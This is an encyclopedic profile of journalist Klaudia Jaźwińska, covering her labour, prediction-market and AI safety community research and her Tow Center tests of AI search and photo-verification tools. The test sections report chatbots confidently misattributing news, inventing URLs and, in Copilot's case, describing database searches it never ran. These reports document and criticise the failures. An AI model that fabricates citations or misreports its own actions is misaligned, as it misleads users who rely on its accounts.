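# Klaudia Jaźwińska: research on AI, journalism and the AI safety community

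## Education, career and fields of work

Klaudia Jaźwińska is an American journalist and researcher who studies the dealings between news organisations and technology companies. She leads the Platforms and Publishers project at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and was previously an Emerging Scholar at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

Two pieces of Jaźwińska's work matter to debates about AI. The first is a widely reported test from March 2025, in which she and a Tow Center colleague checked how AI search tools cite the news. She wrote on Bluesky that the test covered 1,600 queries and eight tools, and that all the tools "did pretty poorly". The second is a 2024 paper, written with four Princeton colleagues, about the people who work to reduce grave risks from advanced AI and how they produce knowledge. Both subjects have some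 connection to her earlier work, much of which is about who can hold technology companies to account.

### Education

Jaźwińska graduated from Lehigh University in Pennsylvania in 2018 with a BA in journalism and global studies. According to a Lehigh profile, she joined the student newspaper, *The Brown and White*, in her first weeks and was its editor in chief by her final semester. A summer project drew her towards technology, according to the same profile. She and an interdisciplinary team studied how social media algorithms affect the news people read and their political engagement. They built a prototype app, Polytics, which scanned a user's feed, estimated the political leaning of its news sources and suggested others. Jaźwińska told the university that before the project she had not thought as much about how new technology was affecting society.

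In December 2017, The Brown and White (2017) reported that Jaźwińska, its managing editor, had become Lehigh's first Marshall Scholar in 40 years. Marshall Scholarships fund two years of graduate study in the United Kingdom for young Americans, and Jaźwińska was one of 43 recipients in 2018, according to Cardiff University's *Marshall Scholar* (2018). Jaźwińska planned to study data journalism at Cardiff for a year, then international relations at Cambridge for a year.

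Only the first half of the plan survived. At Cardiff, Jaźwińska took an MSc in computational and data journalism, which teaches reporters to find patterns in data sets and to build stories from them. She often found herself at odds with the instructors. She wanted to know who had collected a data set, what they had asked, and what biases a journalist would pass on by trusting it, and she told Lehigh University that the answers did not satisfy her. (The questions are good ones, and they apply just as well to her own later tests of AI products, where the results depend on which articles and which prompts the testers chose.)

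Jaźwińska gave up Cambridge for the London School of Economics, where she took an MSc in media and communications on the "Data and Society" track. For her thesis, she interviewed activists inside the technology industry about their efforts to hold their employers responsible for social harms. While she was there, the Marshall Scholarships page *Klaudia Jazwinska* listed her ambition as reporting on "digital justice and algorithmic accountability".

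### Fellowships and Princeton

Jaźwińska received a 2020 journalism fellowship from FASPE, the Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics, according to her profile from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. FASPE teaches professional ethics to students and early-career practitioners in fields such as journalism, law and medicine by examining how members of those professions acted in Nazi Germany.

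The Columbia Journalism Review's biography of Jaźwińska lists two more affiliations, Our Data Bodies and the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, but gives no dates or duties for either. Our Data Bodies is a research and organising project that worked with residents of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles on how institutions collect and use data about marginalised people. The Institute for Rebooting Social Media was a research programme at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. It opened in autumn 2021 and was planned to run for three years. The centre's *The Institute for Rebooting Social Media* lists its subjects as misinformation, privacy breaches, harassment and the governance of online content. Its funders included the Knight Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to the centre's retrospective, *Reboot Rebuild Reimagine* (2026), the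 institute hosted 23 visiting professors and ran a fellowship for 13 researchers, entrepreneurs and industry professionals. It also hired early-career academics and technology workers to pursue individual projects.

Jaźwińska was in the first class of the Emerging Scholars programme at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), with Kenia Hale and Christelle Tessono, according to CITP. The programme hires people with a bachelor's degree as salaried research staff for two years and gives them coursework and mentoring alongside the research, according to Freedom to Tinker's *CITP Emerging Scholars Application is Open*. CITP brings together academics from several disciplines to study how digital technologies affect society and to inform policymakers, journalists and the public. It belongs jointly to the university's schools of engineering and of public and international affairs,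 according to Princeton Engineering's *Center for Information Technology Policy*. She listed her research interests there as how technology affects workers and how policymakers, academics and the press can hold powerful technology companies accountable.

### The study of labour organisers

*Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022), Jaźwińska's main publication from those years that is not about AI, reflects both interests. It examines how people who organise workers at American technology companies protect themselves and one another. Jaźwińska and her four co-authors contributed equally. Between October and December 2021 they interviewed 29 people who had organised collective action at a non-union workplace in the previous five years. They defined "tech worker" broadly, to include, for example, a software engineer at a bank or a marketer at a software company. They also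 counted as an "organiser" anyone who had talked to at least one colleague to gauge or win support for a union, a petition, a walkout or some other joint action.

The study used threat modelling, a method from information security that involves listing what a group needs to protect, identifying who threatens it, and weighing the burden of each defence. The organisers faced two different threats. One was management, which could retaliate or get hold of the group's plans. Ordinary digital security helped with this, and organisers moved conversations off company-owned technology and tightly controlled who could see what. The other threat was conflict with fellow workers, where encryption was of little use. Moderating discussions, building trust and a good deal of emotional labour helped, but all of these became harder once everyone worked from home.

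The stock advice to "just use Signal", an encrypted messaging app, fell short because organisers have to reach colleagues with very different levels of technical skill, and a tool that keeps the boss out may also exclude some of those colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues noted that most privacy research focuses on protecting individuals, but organisers said that safety in numbers depended on showing management a united front. One worker's privacy can therefore conflict with the group's safety. The researchers asked software designers to state plainly how much of a team's files and messages an administrator can read, and to build better tools for making decisions as a group.

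The 29 interviews are good evidence of the kinds of risk organisers met and how they reasoned about them, but they cannot show how common retaliation is, and they leave out the employers' side. The authors acknowledged that the sample leaned towards full-time employees over gig workers and contractors. They described themselves as researchers and organisers who had worked in the industry, a background that probably helped them win trust but also put them close to one side of the dispute. In a 2022 press release, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy blamed the retaliation on the spike in remote work and the revival of organising. This went further than the evidence, because interviews can record that organisers saw such a link but can't establish it.

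Jaźwińska used the same method in her research on AI. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) announced a talk by Shazeda Ahmed on two joint projects in progress, one on how the AI safety community produces knowledge and one on how people work in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Ahmed holds a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and has done fieldwork in Beijing on how companies and the state collaborate on China's social credit system. She worked on the projects with four CITP colleagues, Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. Ahlawat, a software engineer and writer, was also an Emerging Scholar, and Karen Rouse of CITP listed surveillance and the competing approaches to AI ethics among her interests. Wang had already worked with Jaźwińska on the labour study, and later returned to the subject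 of technology workers who organise in a paper by Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025).

### The Tow Center and prediction markets

The Tow Center studies how technology changes the way people produce and consume news. It is part of Columbia's journalism school and a partner of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), a magazine about the press that publishes much of the centre's work. Jaźwińska leads the Platforms and Publishers project, which documents relations between technology companies and news organisations through reports, interviews and a public tracker of deals and lawsuits.

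Nushin Rashidian was a research lead on the project before Jaźwińska took charge of it. Rashidian wrote for it with Pete Brown, then a senior research fellow at the centre, who later became one of Jaźwińska's co-authors. Jaźwińska most often tests AI products with Aisvarya Chandrasekar. The Tow Center's *Publications* lists joint articles by the two on chatbots, photo verification and AI agents, and one by Chandrasekar alone on how a chatbot's memory of its user can shape the information it supplies.

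Jaźwińska's contributor page at Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, places her work at the intersection of media, labour and technology policy. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, lists her as a guest contributor.

Her most developed recent article outside AI is the sole-authored *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). On a prediction market, users bet on future events. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so traders read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance. Starting in November 2025, the two best-known markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, signed partnerships with publishers including CNN, CNBC and Dow Jones to put live betting data into news coverage. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued that the data help audiences understand what may happen next. Jaźwińska asked what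 the companies were getting in return.

Her answer concerns regulation. American states regulate gambling, while a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees financial derivatives. Companies like Kalshi would much prefer to be regulated by the federal agency, whose chair had promised the "minimum effective dose of regulation". But sports bets make up the vast majority of activity on their platforms, and that looks a lot like gambling. By April 2026 the companies faced more than twenty federal lawsuits accusing them of running illegal gambling businesses, and two senators had introduced a bill to bar federally regulated platforms from listing sports contracts. To defend their standing as financial platforms, the companies need to visibly offer contracts on politics, economics and culture. News organisations supply the events to bet on and lend the markets respectability.

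This is a plausible inference. Jaźwińska wrote only that the wish to avoid a patchwork of state rules "may help explain" the partnerships. The financial terms are mostly secret, and neither company answered CJR's request for comment. The publishers' motive is easier to guess. She cited the journalist Danny Funt, who compared the deals to publishers' earlier ones with sports betting firms, such as ESPN's with DraftKings and the Associated Press's with FanDuel. Some saw those earlier deals as a necessary evil for companies fighting to survive. She also discussed the communication scholar Nik Usher's point that sports bookmakers, by contrast, never claimed their odds could improve on journalism.

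The article is uneven on the value of the data. Bettors are not a representative sample of the public, a determined trader can move a price, and a market in war or political collapse lets people bet on suffering. These are solid reasons for an editor to hesitate before presenting a market price as if it were a poll. Jaźwińska also wrote that markets can offer real predictive insight only if some participants have non-public information, which would mean insider trading. This claim is too strong, because a market can also pool public information scattered among many traders or reward the people who analyse it best, which is the standard case for prediction markets. The warning to publishers rests on the secrecy of the deals and on what the markets stand to gain from them, so it does not need this claim.

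### Search tools, crawlers and licences

The Tow Center's work on AI assumes familiarity with how the web works. A traditional search engine indexes web pages, ranks those that match a query and returns a list of links, each with a short extract. Readers who want the full story click through to the publisher, which can show them advertising or sell them a subscription.

A generative search tool is a chatbot that searches the web and answers in its own words. It typically turns the user's question into one or more searches, retrieves some pages and uses a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) to write a reply. The reply may not link to its sources, and a reader who is satisfied with it may never visit the publisher's site. There is also more room for error than with a search engine, which can rank a poor page first but still shows the reader whose page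 it is. A generative tool can retrieve the wrong page, misstate the right one, or credit a real publisher with something it never published. It can also skip the search and answer from what the model learned in training.

Both kinds of tool depend on crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and collect their content. Search companies have used them for decades to build their indexes. AI companies also use them to gather text for training models and to fetch a page when a user asks about it. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to specify which parts of the site each crawler may visit. A newspaper might disallow GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, but allow Google's search crawler so that the paper's articles still appear in search results. Crawler operators can ignore the file, so a publisher who wants to enforce these limits has to block the crawler's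 traffic by other means.

The alternative to keeping AI companies out is to charge them. In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher, or gives it something else of value such as access to its software, for the use of its content. A deal may cover training, the display of articles in a chatbot's answers, or both, and the parties often keep the terms to themselves. A publisher that finds its work in use without a contract can also go to court. Jaźwińska took up that choice in a 2025 article for the Tow Center, *Lawsuit or License?*

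## A qualitative study of the AI safety community

Jaźwińska's research on AI safety dates from her time at Princeton. Many people in the field use the term "AI safety" to mean the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing grave harm, including human extinction. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang set out to explain how a fairly small group of people worried about such harm became an influential field. Ahmed, the first author, has since discussed the study in several interviews, where she often goes further than the paper and speaks only for herself.

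### The question and the materials

The five researchers asked what social, intellectual and organisational practices built the "AI safety epistemic community" and keep it going. They use "epistemic community" to mean a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the habits and assumptions it uses to produce knowledge and to decide what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the phrase "epistemic cultures" to compare particle physicists with molecular biologists, who had very different ideas of what makes a result trustworthy. Every research field has an epistemic culture, so the term is not a criticism.

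Much of this community's culture rests on three ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with one's money and career. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities of our time. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If the future could hold vast numbers of people, even a small reduction in existential risk may be worth more than a great deal of help to people alive now. Many in the community think advanced AI is the largest existential risk.

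In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was committing large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. Ahmed had met people from these circles throughout graduate school at Berkeley and thought of them as tightly clustered but outside the mainstream, she told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She wanted to study what a sudden influx of money would do. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said the group therefore started from the fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had vanished by 2023, but by 2024 it was larger than ever.

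The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative about the community or too quick to generalise, and he attributed this to pressure within computing not to criticise it. The contributors reviewed one another's work for the special issue, so the final round of review probably included few people inclined to argue the AI safety side. That is a reason to give the paper less weight, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

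### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues traced the AI safety community through four "core sites": web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They opened with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student society, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research from the same forums in their spare time. Each step makes the next one easier, without anyone having to persuade the student of a complete doctrine.

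The career advice comes largely from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and runs a job board sorted by cause. Ahmed told Overthink that its AI listings had come to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. AI safety attracted many of its early recruits because it was neglected, and a newcomer can expect to make more difference in a nearly empty field than in a crowded one. Ahmed objects that AI safety is now well funded and no longer neglected. Supporters could reply that spending on safety is still tiny compared with spending on making AI more capable.

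On LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and users vote posts up or down. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, a post on the forum, this gatekeeping deters low-effort writing and filters for rigour. It could also filter for agreement, since the people who judge a newcomer's reasoning already share many assumptions. The term "field-building" in the paper's title comes from the community. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* applies it to efforts to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community".

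Some insiders dislike the recruiting logic as well. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, also on LessWrong, mocks what it calls the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", that people double their impact by recruiting two others like themselves. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

Forecasting turns the community's concerns into numbers. Participants estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. These estimates spread easily. Hendrix mentioned that Senator Chuck Schumer asked those present at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to disaster. Nobody can build up a checkable record of predicting human extinction, as forecasters can with elections. A figure like 10 per cent may honestly summarise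 someone's judgement, but a senator who hears it learns very little about the reasoning behind it.

Ahmed described people posting research to the forums without peer review and building on each other's results quickly because they think the matter is urgent. Much machine learning research is also shared as unreviewed preprints, so this is a difference of degree. Grants also drew in outsiders. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching, and according to Ahmed they treated the money like any other grant and did not ask what project it served.

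She also told Hendrix that some forum users had advised one another to play down links to effective altruism. When a philosopher asked her whether the community had anything like the disclosure rules for research funded by the tobacco industry, she said it had "a hard opposite". This is a serious charge, but a few forum posts are not enough to establish how many people followed the advice.

Prize competitions pay people to work on the community's questions. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund announced the AI Worldview Prize. The fund published its probabilities for three propositions and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate past a stated threshold.

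| Proposition | Fund's estimate | Estimate needed to win $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | Below 7% or above 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | Below 10% or above 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | Below 30% |

For the first two propositions, the prize rose to $1.5 million for an argument that moved the estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent.

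The thresholds slightly favoured sceptics, although the contest can look at first like a community paying to have its beliefs confirmed. A probability of 15 per cent means odds of about 0.18 to 1. An entrant had to cut those odds by a factor of about 2.3 to reach 7 per cent, but raise them by a factor of about 3.1 to reach 35 per cent. The thresholds for the second proposition also favoured sceptics, and there was no reward for raising the estimate on the third.

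The contest's questions limited how entrants could disagree. Someone who thinks AGI is too vague to forecast, or that AI's main dangers have nothing to do with losing control of it, could enter only by expressing that view as a low probability. The fund itself also judged whether an essay had changed its mind, though it planned a separate panel of expert forecasters as a check. The contest could therefore reward people for disagreeing with the fund's answers while still spreading its questions, which is roughly the kind of influence the First Monday paper is about. The fund never paid the prizes, because FTX collapsed before the December deadline. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety, ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023 and awarded $225,000.

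### What such a study can establish

A study of this kind can show how a community forms, recruits and gets others to listen. Anyone can trace the path from forum to job board to technology company, and the funding was public too. But the study can't show whether AI threatens human survival, because a belief can be true or false whether people came to it through student societies and grants or through the best journals.

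Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues wrote that understanding the AI safety community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's knowledge claims. This is true for outsiders who have to take those claims on trust, but an argument's social history matters much less to anyone who can examine the argument directly. A policymaker who can't assess an argument about AI has good reason to ask who paid for it, who checked it, and whether the experts who agree with it reached their views independently.

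A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with parallel communities, which the researchers said they would not explore in depth. Other growing fields also run fellowships, give career advice and offer prizes. Without a similar study of, say, AI ethics or early climate science, it is hard to tell which of these practices are peculiar to AI safety and which are common to young fields with rich donors.

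### One community or several?

The paper's central claim is that overlapping groups have merged into one coherent epistemic community. Ahmed has given some evidence against a strong version of this claim. She told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were earnest, that not all were effective altruists or longtermists, and that the community was very divided on regulation. She has also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the company.

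In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They regret that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems, or were a branch of safety engineering. On their account, work on biased hiring software is AI safety too, and the community that Ahmed and her co-authors studied is one part of the field that has come to use the whole field's name. The two accounts are compatible, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini are asking what the term should cover and the Princeton group described who had been using it.

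*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper by sociologists, offers a more direct rival description of AI safety, as a "space between fields". It maps collaborations and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect academic and commercial institutions. It also examines how technical experiments make speculative risks tangible, for example by building a small artificial setting in which a model misbehaves. A space between fields has looser borders than a community with clearly defined shared values, and people can pass through it without committing to much.

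Publication records fit the looser picture fairly well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers published between 2020 and 2025. Just over a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and another fifth are on red-teaming, attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Almost none cover the catastrophic risks that feature in the field's public case. Two explanations are probably each true in part. One is that most published safety research has become ordinary machine learning, done by people with no particular view about the far future. The other is that the catastrophic arguments still appear on the forums, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

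The same records support the authors' view that the AI safety community is separate from AI ethics. Conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97 per cent of the safety papers, while the three ethics venues published only 63 of them. Across more than 6,000 safety and ethics papers, researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, and the links between the two fields are few and fragile.

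Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues noted that people often treat AI safety as directly opposed to "AI ethics", a label for researchers, advocates and activists who stress well-documented harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Ahmed has said that the opposition never made sense to her and that many people who study the social and political effects of AI, herself included, don't describe their work as AI ethics. The two groups do differ in the evidence they use. According to *Whose Safety?*, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 69 per cent of ethics papers, and only about 1 per cent of safety papers study people.

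Observers closer to AI safety have also worried about its insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes the community had made. Their answers differed, but insularity and a shortage of independent thought came up repeatedly. The Princeton group and a fair number of the people it studied agree at least on this point.

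The claim that there is a single community therefore best fits the forums, funders and career programmes, where the same few ideas and institutions recur. It is weakest for researchers who publish technical safety papers at mainstream conferences, many of whom may never have needed those ideas.

### The field since the study, and the paper's reception

AI safety has grown more public since 2024. 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were turning to online video after a decade in which wealthy technology donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profits. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British group, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. LessWrong doesn't reach an audience of that size, and a study of the four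 sites in the First Monday paper would miss most of this activity.

The move may have come late. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the protest group PauseAI condemned, suggests that a technical community gave warnings before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

Older routes to influence remain in use. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes a fight over such funding and refers to Politico's 2023 report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created the institute, which paid for fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. The Princeton group had argued that members spread across industry, academia and policy organisations would keep the community's ideas in circulation. Fellowships like these are a good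 example, though they don't show that the fellows changed any votes.

Published replies to the paper from people in AI safety are hard to find. When a user posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were about how hard the text was to read. The most constructive response is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which praises the paper's rich description of how the community organises itself but criticises it for setting no minimum standards for research. It proposes a code that would require transparent verification where the community relies on trust and reputation, and would turn the habit of sharing ideas on forums into a duty to publish research materials. Outsiders could then at least check the claims of a close-knit group. This seems a sensible use of the study, and it doesn't require anyone to decide first whether the community is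 right about AI.

Critics of the field cite the paper for its account of the community's culture. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on it to describe the outlook behind much current research and policymaking. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote the paper's judgement that proposals from the community "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". They read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define those values and use people's preferences as a stand-in, such as which of two answers a person likes better.

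The researchers sampled papers that cite four well-known works, all about training models on human preferences, so it is unsurprising that preferences came up often. The failure to define values is the more informative result, because nothing in how they chose the papers made it likely.

### The interviews with alignment researchers

Jaźwińska is not an author of that 2026 paper, which is separate from the second project that she, Ahmed and their three Princeton colleagues began. For that project, they interviewed people who work on alignment. Ahmed told Overthink that they wanted to know what these people do every day and how they can tell whether they are making progress. Published papers rarely answer these questions. In May 2025, Ahmed was due to give a talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, presenting "preliminary findings" from an interview study of alignment workers, according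 to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). No paper from the project appears to have been published since.

Jaźwińska does not seem to have published her own view of AI risk, and a paper with five authors is weak evidence of it. Shazeda Ahmed described Jaźwińska's view of press coverage in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. Ahmed said that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that readers might take their views for the consensus of the field. She said that Jaźwińska "increasingly believes", based on their recent research, that this is a distortion. Whether a fifth is too many depends on the list's purpose, and a magazine that ranks influence may be right to include people whose views most researchers reject, provided it doesn't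 present them as typical.

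## Tests of AI search tools, image checking and browsers

At the Tow Center, Jaźwińska mostly studies products, unlike in the AI safety study, for which she and her colleagues studied people. She asks AI tools questions with known answers and counts the mistakes.

In its first test, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations from articles by 20 publishers. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), 153 answers were partly or wholly wrong, and ChatGPT signalled doubt in only seven. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked its search crawler, so some errors were to be expected, but at least 113 of the other 160 answers were also partly or wholly wrong. Asking the same question again usually produced a different answer. In one case, ChatGPT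 first credited a Washington Post article to the New York Times, then gave the right paper, date and link on a second try.

OpenAI called this "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data. The Tow Center had described its method to the company but had not shared the data before publication. The complaint about the data no longer applied once they were public, but the objection that the task was atypical also applies to the larger test that followed.

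### Eight search tools and 1,600 queries

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar extended the test to eight generative search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro (the paid version), DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. They chose 20 publishers with differing attitudes to AI companies, including some with licensing deals and some with lawsuits under way. They drew ten articles at random from each publisher and picked an excerpt from each article by hand. They gave every excerpt to every tool, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL.

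The test included only excerpts whose original appeared in Google's first three results. Since an ordinary search engine can do the task, it is reasonable to expect a rival product to do it too. But the comparison with Google is one-sided, because this selection guarantees that Google succeeds and leaves out any excerpt that Google would miss and a chatbot might find.

The researchers graded by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and URL. They labelled an answer "partially incorrect" if it got some of these right and others wrong, and gave incomplete answers and refusals their own labels.

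Overall, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Dead links probably account for part of Grok 3's error rate. Of its 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often invented a web address even when it had identified the article correctly. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

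Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar had expected the tools to decline or express doubt when they couldn't trace an excerpt, but most rarely did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

They also reported that Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) gave more right answers than their free equivalents but had higher error rates. Both can rise because a tool that declines to answer less often has more chances to be right or wrong. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

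| Invented example, 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tool | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Paid tool | 48 | 47 | 5 |

The paid tool answers 20 questions that the free one declines, getting 8 right and 12 wrong. If a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, the user is better off with the free tool. Someone checking who wrote a quotation would normally prefer no answer to a false attribution, so the researchers' complaint is fair for news.

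### Blocked crawlers and licensed articles

In these tests, articles sometimes turned up even when their publishers had asked crawlers to stay away. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had disallowed its crawler. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, though the magazine had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers and had no deal with the company.

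This can happen innocently. Other publications quote and describe articles, and sites such as Yahoo News republish them under licence. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT traced a New York Times quotation to a website that had plagiarised the whole piece. But a republished copy would usually lead a tool to the copy's address, and a fully correct answer needed the original's. An ordinary search index is a better innocent explanation for the National Geographic result. The test used only excerpts that Google could find, so a tool with access to an index like Google's could have learned an article's headline and address without visiting the page.

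Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar acknowledged other possible explanations and wrote only that Perplexity "may have disregarded" National Geographic's preferences. The suspicion is reasonable because the developer Robb Knight and Wired had separately reported evidence that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. National Geographic's server logs could help settle the question, but neither the magazine nor Perplexity answered the researchers.

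Permission did not guarantee accuracy either. No publisher in the sample blocked Copilot, which shares a crawler with Microsoft's Bing search engine, yet Copilot had the highest rate of refusals. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, and Gemini gave one completely correct answer in the whole test. (It also refused some questions because the excerpt seemed to be about politics.)

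The tools were also inconsistent in citing publishers with licensing deals. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no URL for it. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three Texas Tribune articles despite a partnership with the Tribune. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

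These cases show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation. They can't show that deals make no difference on average, because ten excerpts per publisher is a tiny sample and publishers with deals may differ from the others in ways that affect how easy their work is to find. In May 2026, Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska made only the narrower claim, writing in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* that existing deals "don't guarantee accurate representation or consistent attribution".

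### Replies, limits and headlines

The researchers contacted every AI company in the March 2025 test. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI sent nearly the same statement as before, about helping users discover publishers' work through summaries, quotes and links. Microsoft said it respected robots.txt.

The authors acknowledged that their task may not reflect how people normally use these tools, and that a second run would probably have produced different outputs, since they ran each query only once per tool. They could see a publisher's robots.txt file but not any other blocking tools it used. They did not intend the findings to extend to all models or news organisations.

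Press coverage left out most of these details. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported in Fortune that the tools were wrong over 60 per cent of the time "when citing news", but that figure includes incorrect answers that were hedged. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* described the queries as "basic questions about news articles", but they asked each tool to identify the particular page a passage came from. Citing sources for an ordinary question is easier, because the tool can choose which pages to cite and link to those it has just retrieved. It may still misstate what those pages say, which this test did not measure. The magazine that published the study contributed to some of the confusion with its subheading, "They're all bad at citing news."

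### Photographs and newsroom benchmarks

For *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, August 2025), Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska gave seven models ten real news photographs by professional photojournalists. They asked whether each picture was real and for its location, date and source. They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right place, date and photographer, and 14 of 280 did. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was correct just over a quarter of the time. If each model had an equal share of the queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six models gave about three in total.

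The paper's explanation is that the models mostly weren't matching images. A reverse image search turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. The chatbots generally described the picture in words and then searched for those words. This worked for Perplexity on a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. It used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water to find the right event and eventually the right photographer. Grok identified much the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and settled on Venice, Italy. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen in Morocco, wrecked by an earthquake, for one in Ukraine; both pictures fit a description like "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen".

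Every model also labelled at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated. Copilot produced an entirely fictitious report on one picture, with nonexistent metadata and database searches it had not run.

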